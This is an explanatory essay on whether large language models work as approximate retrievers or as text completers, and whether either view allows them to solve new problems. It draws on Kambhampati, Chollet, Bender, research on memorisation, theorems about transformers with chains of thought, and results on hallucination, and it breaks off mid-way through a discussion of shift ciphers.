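# Are language models information retrievers or text completers, and can either solve new problems?

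## The two descriptions and what each predicts

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People tend to describe an LLM either as a retriever, which returns approximations of text from its training data, or as a completer, which continues a text in a likely way, like a much larger version of a phone's autocomplete. Critics have used both descriptions to argue that an LLM cannot solve a problem unless somebody has already written down the solution.

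Whether the descriptions are accurate and whether that conclusion follows are separate questions. People often conflate three things in this debate: how developers trained the model, how the model computes an answer, and how new the answer is. Being right about one may not help answer the others.

### How developers train and use a language model

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is in effect one very long formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

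In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed the model a huge body of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next in the text. The standard penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.69 if p is 0.5 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A model with only this training is called a base model.

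A user supplies a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks a token (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it: p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on.

A base model may continue a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would, so developers train it further. Some of this training is more imitation, this time of example dialogues. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts, people or programs score them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring can be automatic, since a program can check a final number or run code. Models trained with a lot of RL typically write a chain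 of thought, which is intermediate text, before the final answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so the model does more computation on a question when it writes more.

A model can take on a task from a few examples or a set of instructions in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a user can give the model three made-up words with made-up plurals and ask for the plural of a fourth.

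A library catalogue keeps each record separately under an index. A query either matches a record, which comes back exactly as the librarian entered it, or matches nothing. An LLM has no separate records. Training adjusted the same weights on every text, and the model gives probabilities for any input, including nonsense, so it has no built-in equivalent of "not found". Many chat products attach a search engine to the model. This is retrieval in the catalogue's sense, but it happens outside the model, which then continues a prompt containing the search results.

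### The retrieval account

The retrieval account holds that an LLM's answers are approximate recalls and blends of text, or of solution templates, that the model stored in training. Its best-known proponents do not claim that an LLM works like the catalogue. Their most quoted phrase is from *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), in which Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, wrote that LLMs are good at "universal approximate retrieval". He contrasted them with databases, because an LLM rebuilds a completion of the prompt word by word, from probabilities, and so cannot guarantee to reproduce even a text it has seen. Kambhampati thinks this looseness produces both the inventions people enjoy and the falsehoods they complain about.

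Kambhampati also calls LLMs "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an old, simple kind of language model that estimates the next token from the n−1 tokens before it, classically by counting what followed the same sequence in a large body of text. He notes that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3,001-gram model in this sense. This is a fair description of the model's inputs and outputs, but it can't be literally true of how the model works inside. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 3,000-token sequences has about 14,000 digits, and almost none of those sequences has ever occurred in any text, so no table of counts could cover them. The model must use its weights to estimate the next token some other way, and most of the argument is about how it does so.

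Kambhampati argues that planning requires search, because a planner has to combine actions so that one step doesn't undo another. The slides for *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) add an argument from speed. A model spends constant time on each token, so it guesses at an undecidable question (one that no algorithm can settle in general) as fast as at a trivial one. When an LLM gets a plan right, he thinks it is more likely to have seen something similar than to have worked the plan out. He compares this with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions, and an LLM has been trained on nearly all of those lists. To separate the two explanations, his group disguised the names of objects and actions in planning puzzles,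 and GPT-4's success rate fell sharply.

The argument from speed is dated because the slides predate the reasoning models that OpenAI and others began to release in late 2024. These models may generate a few hundred tokens on an easy question and many thousands on a hard one, so their computation per answer varies even though their computation per token is fixed.

A worse difficulty is that "retrieval" can be defined too broadly to test. Kambhampati argues that if an LLM improves after further training on solved planning problems, the training has only converted planning into memory-based retrieval, much as slow deliberation in a person becomes habit. But suppose the model then solves a million puzzles whose solutions appear nowhere in its training data. If that still counts as retrieval, the word no longer distinguishes a stored answer from a learned method, and no experiment could count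 against the account. To be testable, the account must mean something narrower, namely that a model performs worse as problems resemble its training text less.

Kambhampati recommends using LLMs in an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo, in which the LLM proposes candidate plans, a separate program with a correct model of the task checks each one, and the program's criticisms go back into the prompt for another try. He calls LLMs' ability to generate ideas "amazing" and does not conclude that they are useless on problems nobody has solved. But he denies that an LLM can guarantee that its own output is correct, and by his standard real reasoning requires showing from first principles that a hunch is right. A lucky guess fails that standard, though it could still be a correct solution that nobody had before.

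Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, believes that language models have an enormous memory and are good at retrieving from it, but do not invent solutions to new problems. He attributes this to their training on text, and favours systems that use video and other sensory data to learn how the physical world behaves.

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, gives the most exact version. He argues that an LLM stores small programs as well as answers. A pupil who has learned the recipe for ax + b = c can solve 3x + 5 = 2 without having seen that equation, and Chollet grants that LLMs do this too; he thinks it is most of what they do. But LLMs learn these programs by fitting a smooth function to examples, and such a function generalises by interpolation. It is reliable between and near the examples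 and unreliable far from them, like a curve drawn through measurements between 0 and 10 and then read off at 40. A model can also blend neighbouring programs, which extends its range a little. According to Chollet, a model on its own cannot build a new program out of known parts, for instance by working out how to solve ax + b = c from only the four operations of arithmetic. He allowed that an LLM inside a search process might manage it, and he designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, to measure the ability.

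Chollet likens the two abilities to two kinds of pupil, one who improvises and one who has done all the homework but cannot deviate from it. It isn't obvious that these pupils differ in kind. The improviser may have learned more general recipes, in which case they differ only in degree and a better model could close the gap.

### The completion account

The completion account is the view that an LLM is best understood as producing a likely continuation of the text in front of it. Its most famous statement is the metaphor of a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), from a 2021 paper by the computational linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, following probabilities of how they combine, without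 reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other subjects, such as the environmental effects of training and the prejudices in large datasets.

Journalists have used the parrot metaphor for both descriptions. TIME's short profile *Margaret Mitchell* claims that systems like ChatGPT are little more than "high-powered autocomplete tools". El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) says that the models repeat their training data probabilistically, which is closer to the retrieval account.

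The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound, and Kambhampati uses both. Under a slide heading that contains the words "approximate retrieval", he states that LLMs "do not index and retrieve" and only ever hallucinate completions to the prompt, in the same distribution as their training text. These claims are consistent because he uses completion to describe the output and approximate retrieval to explain why the output is so often right.

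In 2026, Mitchell published a clarification titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, and Bender published one titled *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. The phrase "stochastic parrot" originally applied to language models, while "AI" covers much more. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" names no coherent set of technologies, because programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves or generate text are separate systems, and LLMs are only the text generators.

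In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) draws on Mitchell's piece and goes through the central passage of the 2021 paper line by line. In that passage, Bender and her co-authors hold that generated text is not based on an intention to communicate, a picture of the world, or an idea of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio takes this as a claim about what the text is based on, not about the whole system around it. He still finds the part about the reader the hardest to accept, because developers use human ratings to adjust the text to an imagined reader.

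The metaphor rests on the claim that language models manipulate only the form of language and that human readers supply the meaning by reflex, as Bender told El País. In 2020, she and the linguist Alexander Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. The octopus taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can handle small talk. But when a bear approaches the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

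The completion account comes no closer than this to a claim about new problems, and the claim depends on the premise that patterns in form cannot provide what the task requires. Some philosophers would reject that premise. According to conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. "Postage stamp" gets its meaning from "payment", "letter" and "delivery", so once credit cards had become a form of payment, anyone who knew those relations knew that a card would buy a stamp. Text contains many such relations, and an octopus that had read libraries of text about bears, sticks and levers would be in a better position than one that had read only one couple's messages.

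The dispute may not matter much for problem solving. A chess program has no communicative intent, yet it finds moves nobody has played. Bender includes programs that calculate good moves in chess and Go on her list of separate, purpose-built systems, and she credits none of them with intelligence. Someone could agree with her entirely about meaning and still expect an LLM to solve some new problems.

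Bender (2024) also made a stronger claim in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. She began with the textbook definition of a language model as a model of a distribution. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she then said that when the output is correct "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. Her claim does not follow from the completion account. An LLM's answer depends closely on the question, while the toy's has nothing to do with it. If the likeliest continuation of a certain kind of question is true 95 times in 100, a good completer will be right about that often. Bender has a point if she means only that pretraining rewards likelihood, and so rewards truth only to the extent that likely text is true. Even that applies less after RL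 on checked answers, which rewards being right.

### Learned procedures

Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* recounts a public debate on whether LLMs "really understand" or are "just mimicking training data." Bender argued that they don't understand. The question leaves out the possibility that a model may acquire a learned procedure in training, a computation that works on inputs it has never seen. This would require neither understanding nor mimicry.

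Addition is the simplest case. There are a trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below one million. If a model trains on a tiny share of them and then adds nearly all of them correctly, it is computing the sums rather than recalling them, though perhaps not by the method schools teach.

The completion account is compatible with a model having learned a procedure, because it describes what the model outputs, not how the model produces it. For example, in a careful text the likely continuation of "8,413 × 6,257 =" is 52,640,141, and a system that has learned to multiply will complete the line that way.

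The conflict with the retrieval account is real, but the border is blurred because Chollet's stored programs are already procedures of a sort. The difference depends on the range of problems a procedure can handle. If a model's addition works only on numbers like those in its training data, Chollet is right to call it memory. If it also works on much longer numbers, in an unfamiliar notation, or as one step of a computation nobody demonstrated, calling it retrieval adds nothing, since a person doing long division retrieves the method too. The same model may well recall the capital of France, compute a sum, and give a plausible but unfounded answer to a third question, so it would be surprising if one account covered every answer.

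The words used to describe language models can assume an answer to these questions. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to "reasoning", "skills" and "chain of thought" as names that make software sound human. They revive advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. The advice is good, and it applies equally to "retrieve" and "parrot", which assume the opposite conclusion.

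### How new is new?

"New problem" is just as ambiguous, so it helps to separate three grades of novelty. A new instance is an unseen problem of a familiar type that a known method solves, such as a quadratic equation with new coefficients. A new combination joins known methods or facts in a way nobody has before, such as using a known inequality from probability to settle a question about networks. A new concept is a method or idea that is not a combination of known ones. Georg Cantor's different sizes of infinity are a fair candidate, although one could object that he compared infinite sets by pairing off their members, a method as old as counting. Whether something counts as a new concept will often be a matter of judgement.

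The critics differ on which new problems an LLM can solve. Chollet thinks an LLM working alone can handle new instances of familiar problems but not new combinations. Kambhampati expects LLMs to fail on even some new instances, such as a familiar puzzle with unfamiliar names. LeCun's remark about invention doesn't specify how new a problem must be for an LLM to fail.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity in a similar way in the 1990s. Her combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, is close to the new combination. Exploratory creativity produces new items within an existing style or set of rules. Its routine cases are new instances, but it also includes harder work, such as proving a difficult theorem by accepted methods. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, making previously impossible ideas possible, and roughly matches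 the new concept. Boden did not intend to rank these types by difficulty. She thought combination was especially hard for computers because they lacked people's rich store of associations. LLMs do have a large store of associations.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and the same distinction applies to machines. A known puzzle with changed numbers may be new to the model but not to history. The solution to an unsolved problem is new in history by definition, yet it may be a routine method that nobody had tried. Solving an open problem therefore shows that the model did not copy the answer, but does not by itself show that the answer is highly novel.

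### Predictions

Each account implies less than the debate suggests. The retrieval account implies that a model's accuracy rises with a problem's resemblance to the training text. It does not imply that a blend of old texts can never be both new and correct, and Kambhampati does not claim this. The completion account implies that the output is likely text, given the prompt and the training. Bender's claims about meaning and chance go beyond that. The view that a model has learned procedures implies only that it will succeed on unseen inputs over some range, so claims about understanding or general intelligence need their own argument. The table includes only what each account implies.

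| | Retrieval account | Completion account | Learned procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare inputs** | Accuracy falls as similar training text becomes scarcer | Output stays fluent; errors lean towards the more usual answer | Accuracy depends on the number and difficulty of the steps, much less on how common the input is |
| **Reworded problems** | Large fall when the new wording hides the resemblance, even if the solution is the same | Some sensitivity to wording; no definite size | Little change, if the model still picks the right procedure |
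| **Tasks defined in the prompt** | Success only where the task resembles a stored one | Success where the prompt makes the continuation predictable; no verdict on unfamiliar rules | Success on made-up rules too, with more errors as the steps multiply |
| **Unsolved problems** | Blends of nearby work; a correct solution is a rare hit that a checker must find | Text that looks like a solution; correctness left open | New instances, and new combinations if procedures can join up; no verdict on new concepts |

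## What training to predict text does and does not imply

Averaged over the N tokens of a body of text, the penalty −log p gives a single number:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N−1)]

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make the next-token loss small. This loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives, so two models that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one looks the answer up and the other works it out.

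### Loss and compression

Arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a file compressor. It uses almost exactly −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a lower loss means a smaller compressed file. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would need 15.6 bits for every token.

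Good compression often requires finding a rule. Suppose a text contains a million different sums of two numbers below one million. A compressor that can't add needs about 20 bits for each answer, or 20 million bits in all, while one that can add needs almost none. But no rule predicts strangers' phone numbers, so a model can only store them. The same loss therefore rewards learning a procedure for some text and memorizing other text.

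Because the loss is an average over tokens, training puts little pressure on a model to predict rare, difficult tokens well. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only about 0.0002, and slightly better predictions of commas could lower it by as much.

### The count table

In *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, the slides for a 2024 tutorial, Kambhampati compares the size of the impossible table of counts with the size of a model. The table would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10^14,097, while the model he discusses has about 175 billion weights, or less than 10¹². He concludes that an LLM compresses the table into a far smaller function, which gives non-zero probabilities to continuations that never occurred in training. He calls this "GENERALIZATION!!!" and adds that the function learns to "abstract"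 and "cluster" over similar sequences.

The argument correctly rules out a table of all possible contexts, but it doesn't rule out a stored copy of the training text, which is much smaller. Kambhampati puts that text at about 600 gigabytes, and 175 billion weights at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, so a compressed copy could fit. A program could find the stored passage most similar to the prompt and continue as that passage did. Such a program would be a retriever, even though it would have an answer for every unseen context.

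Later models have less room to store their training text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes and the text several thousand, so the model can't hold even a well-compressed copy. It can still memorise many passages, and Millière and Buckner note that neural networks can learn millions of randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule. They propose treating pure lookup as a null hypothesis to be refuted with evidence. They call it "Blockhead", after a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses perfectly because its makers have stored a reply to everything anyone might say.

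A model that must generalise may still do so in a shallow way. Kambhampati gives the example of 3-SAT, a problem that lists conditions on true-or-false variables, each mentioning three of them, and asks whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Random problems with fewer than about 4.3 conditions per variable almost always have a solution, and those with more almost never do. Kambhampati suspects that a model trained on a vast number of random problems would learn to check this ratio rather than do the systematic search that settles the question. Checking the ratio would give the right answer nearly every time, but it would fail when eight conditions on three variables rule out all eight assignments, because the ratio is then only 2.7.

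The loss differs little between a shortcut and the real method unless the training text contains many cases that the shortcut gets wrong. Whether the generalisation is shallow therefore depends on the data and on what the network can learn from it, so we can't determine it by counting contexts.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people argue that an LLM cannot reason because it only predicts the next word. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend a careful version of this argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They focus on abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. LLMs often seem to do this. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil, and then pick the battery. Floridi and colleagues think the model has only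 strung together probable sentences about car trouble, which look like reasoning because its training text is full of people explaining things. They describe LLMs as having a stochastic core and an abductive appearance.

They concede that LLMs can recombine known pieces in novel ways and suggest hypotheses that an investigator had missed, but deny that the models check any of these against the world. They also deny that success on reasoning tests shows reasoning, since a model may have seen many similar problems or may benefit from an "ensemble effect" by combining many approaches found in its data.

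Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that newer models reason before they answer. They reply that GPT-5.1 is still a token completer because it produces its hidden intermediate text by the same mechanism. They are right about the mechanism, but they assume that a token completer cannot reason, which is the point in dispute. They also say that successive GPT models added nothing extraordinary except scale and broader data, which leaves out reinforcement learning on answers checked for correctness.

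Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the "Redescription Fallacy". By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only neurons firing. Such an argument also needs evidence that a system of this kind is incapable of the task.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that LLMs are more than next-token predictors because a thing's function can change when its makers redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer added colours and moulds. On their view, WD-40 is still a water displacer, however many people use it as a lubricant, because the company did not reformulate it for that use. LLMs resemble Play-Doh, since developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This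 may be right about what LLMs are for, but it has little bearing on what they can do, just as WD-40 will loosen a hinge whatever its official function.

Their better argument is that describing a model as a next-token predictor can't explain why it has some abilities and not others. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict the next token, but only the second can tell a user how to whisk an egg. Explaining that difference requires describing what each model has learned about relations among words and sentences. Likewise, a model that fails at algebra and one that succeeds both predict the next token.

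Producing text one token at a time does not in itself limit what a model could write. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor can reproduce it, because a text's probability is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a mathematician's proofs follow some distribution, then a perfect next-token predictor for that distribution exists, and it would write equally good proofs.

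The predicted tokens need not be prose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that LLMs work by predicting the next token, but notes that when a program acts on the output, a predicted token can be a choice of action. GeneGPT, a language model that could query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The new information came from the databases, so the score measures the whole system and not only the model.

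Any limits must come from how much a real model can compute per token or from what it learns in training. There are formal results about both.

### What one pass can compute, and what a chain of thought adds

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer all positions can gather information from earlier positions in parallel. A model with 100 layers does 100 sequential rounds of computation before it produces a token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

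Theorists compare a transformer's computation with a circuit of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. Without a chain of thought, and with realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

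TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying numbers of any length, so it covers more than looking things up. Problems in which each step needs the result of the last seem to lie outside it. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps. A person does the swaps one at a time, but a fixed number of parallel rounds is probably not enough once the list is long. This is unproven because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes that contain such problems. Even whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, is open.

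A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, since each token the model writes becomes part of its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens.

Each token records the machine's state at one step, the symbol it wrote on its tape, and whether it moved left or right. The model has no tape, so it uses its own earlier text as memory. To work out which symbol the machine is now reading, the model adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote then.

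In the table below, n is the length of the input, and the limits in the first two rows assume the standard conjectures about these classes.

| Length of chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰; not the cup problem for lists of any length |
| About log n tokens | Little or nothing more |
| About n tokens | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem |
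| About n² tokens | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

These results limit Kambhampati's argument from speed, because constant time per token rules out long sequential work in a single pass but not the same work spread over many tokens. The limit at P is also not specific to transformers. Kambhampati notes that planning in general is harder than anything believed to be in P, but no ordinary program solves every planning problem quickly either.

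The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered design, and they say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The idealisation matters less now because Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that standard attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given an unlimited chain of thought. They still call linking such worst-case results to trained models a central challenge. The theorems do refute the claim that a token completer cannot, in principle, carry out long reasoning.

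### Where next-token training fails

The best-known argument that errors doom next-token prediction, which LeCun has used, is that they accumulate over long answers. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, the chance that all 200 tokens of an answer are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this argument misses the deeper problem because it assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. If it has, a program around the model could detect a mistake and go back. The calculation also assumes that only one answer is acceptable and that no error can be repaired.

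Their own concern is that training may fail to produce a good predictor in the first place, and they built a simple puzzle to show how. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central starting point, and one ends at a goal. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the starting point and the goal, and must write out the path between them. The easy method is to trace the path back from the goal, because only one link leads into each point, and then reverse it.

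During training, the model predicts each token of the correct answer from the correct tokens before it. Once it can see the first point after the start, it can find each later point by looking up the only link that leads onward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every token except that first point, the only one that requires finding the right arm. The model therefore has to learn the whole backward search from the error on a single token, and it doesn't. On a new puzzle with five arms, it picks one at random and follows it to the end, so it is right about a fifth of the time.

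Both a transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed in this way on new puzzles of the same type they had trained on. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once, without seeing the correct earlier ones, solved the problem in some settings. So the architecture could represent the solution, and the training method caused the failure.

The model fails even on new instances of the same puzzle, which suggests that a low loss does not guarantee the right method. But the model saw only finished answers in training. If the training text had included the backward search as a chain of thought, every step would be a lookup, and the difficulty would disappear. Much human writing also leaves out the search. In a published detective story, for example, the author decides who did it and then plants the clues, but a model reading from the start sees the clues first.

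*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test program can distinguish a model's next k tokens from real text, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. A model with the lowest possible loss must therefore get long-range structure right, at least where a test program could detect a mistake. This is compatible with the failure on the starfish puzzle, although the two seem to conflict. A program could easily detect that the puzzle's path ends in the wrong place, so a lower loss exists, but training got stuck before reaching it.

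*Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism to originality. It used small tasks modelled on Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity, in which a model must produce many different outputs that obey a hidden rule and don't appear in its training data. In one task, the model must give two items that share a connection, followed by the connection itself. To do this well, it must choose the connection before the items, even though the connection comes last in the output. Models trained to predict the next token repeated more of their training examples and produced fewer original, valid outputs than models trained to predict several tokens together. Because the tasks were simple and artificial, the finding shows a bias in the training method but doesn't establish a limit on what large models can invent.

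### Why rare facts produce errors

Next-token training also makes a particular kind of falsehood likely. Training for low loss encourages a model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated model must make false claims about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

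The reason comes from a statistical result by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of observations in a sample that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. A calibrated model leaves some probability for those, but the training text doesn't show which dates are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that if a fifth of birthday facts appear once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of them wrong. The paper adds that such errors are avoidable, because a model can answer "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer and so reward guessing.

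Invented facts don't show that LLMs can't reason, though people often cite them as proof. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by thinking harder, so a wrong answer shows only that the model lacks a fact.

### How an imitator can beat its sources

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers to predict the next move in online games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500.

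This worked when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of move is, close to zero, so that the model almost always played the move it rated most probable. Weak players make different mistakes in the same position, while the good move tends to be a common choice, so playing the most common move avoids many of their mistakes. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them by much, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the data.

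The arithmetic is that of a majority vote. Suppose that five judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The majority is therefore right 84% of the time, although no judge does better than 70%. The gain grows when a problem has many steps. If people get each step of a 30-step calculation right 90% of the time, about 4% of them will finish without a mistake. Taking the majority answer of five people at every step would succeed about 77% of the time. The result may be a complete, correct calculation that none of the five wrote. This is the "ensemble effect" that Floridi and colleagues mention. It can produce correct answers that are absent from the data, whether or not one calls it reasoning.

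But voting only helps when the judges' errors are mostly independent and each judge is right more often than wrong. If each of the five judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes a common misconception worse. Voting also can't find an answer that none of the judges would give. If someone had trained a model on European astronomy up to 1500 and taken its most likely answers, the result would have been an Earth-centred system with fewer arithmetic errors.

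*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this averaging "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. In "skill selection", the sources are good at different things, and the model learns which to imitate in each context. A model that writes about tax like an accountant and about rashes like a dermatologist can answer more questions than either, but one of them could have given each answer. In "skill generalisation", the model combines knowledge from different sources to answer questions that no single source could. For example, if one text says where a chemist was born and another says which river runs through that town, a model that names the river when asked about the chemist's birthplace has combined two facts that no source had combined for it. Neither averaging the sources' answers nor choosing the right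 expert could do this.

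## How far answers depend on text seen in training

If language models retrieve information, their answers should depend heavily on particular training texts. The simplest test is whether a model can recite those texts.

### Recitation and storage

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) traces a common definition of memorisation to 2019 work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. On this definition, a model has memorised a string if it produces the second half when given the first half and made to pick the most likely token at each step. Later researchers also counted text as memorised if a cleverly chosen prompt could extract it.

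Morris and colleagues object that reciting a text doesn't prove the model stored it. A model told to repeat "cat" a thousand times will produce a long string it may never have seen in training. One that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have memorised the number or calculated it.

Their alternative measures memory in bits, using the code lengths from arithmetic coding. They compare the probability that the model under test gives a passage x with the probability from a reference model, which stands in for what general patterns would predict:

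memorised bits = log₂ max[p_model(x), p_ref(x)] − log₂ p_ref(x)

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs 60, the tested model has memorised 40 bits of it. A reference model that can calculate powers of two needs almost no bits to encode the value of 2¹⁰⁰, so a correct answer from the tested model counts as generalisation. For ordinary text, the reference was a model trained on far more data, including the same passages. It may have memorised some of them too, in which case the method underestimates memorisation.

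To find out how much a model can store, the researchers trained small transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. But the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test on a different family of transformers.

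At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for each bit it could store. Even a good compressor needs a few bits per token of ordinary prose, so the model could store less than a thousandth of its training text word for word. But a thousandth of 15 trillion tokens is still 15 billion, more than enough to hold every standard textbook exercise.

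The researchers also trained models on web text after removing duplicates. With a very small dataset, a model given the first 32 tokens of a training passage could always recite the rest. As the dataset grew, models did this less often, until they completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. The remaining successes therefore came from good prediction rather than recitation. Models may still recite text that appears many times in the training data, such as a famous poem or a popular puzzle.

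A model can also retain traces of text that it can't recite. In some of these experiments, a simple test based on the model's loss scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying which passages the model had trained on, although the model could not recite any of them. Checking for exact copies is therefore not enough to tell whether memory affects an answer.

### Common and rare problems

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on arithmetic and unit conversion questions whose terms differed in how often they appeared in the training text. They used models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that they could search. The models were more accurate when the terms in a question were common in that text. In some cases, accuracy on questions with the most common tenth of terms was more than 70 percentage points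 higher than on those with the rarest tenth.

If a model had learned a general method of multiplication, its accuracy should not depend so much on which numbers it multiplies. But common numbers are often small or round, so it's hard to tell whether a model does better on them because they're common or because they're easier to multiply.

Shift ciphers separate the two better. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". People online often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and tutorials often use a shift of 1. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, but people seldom use it.

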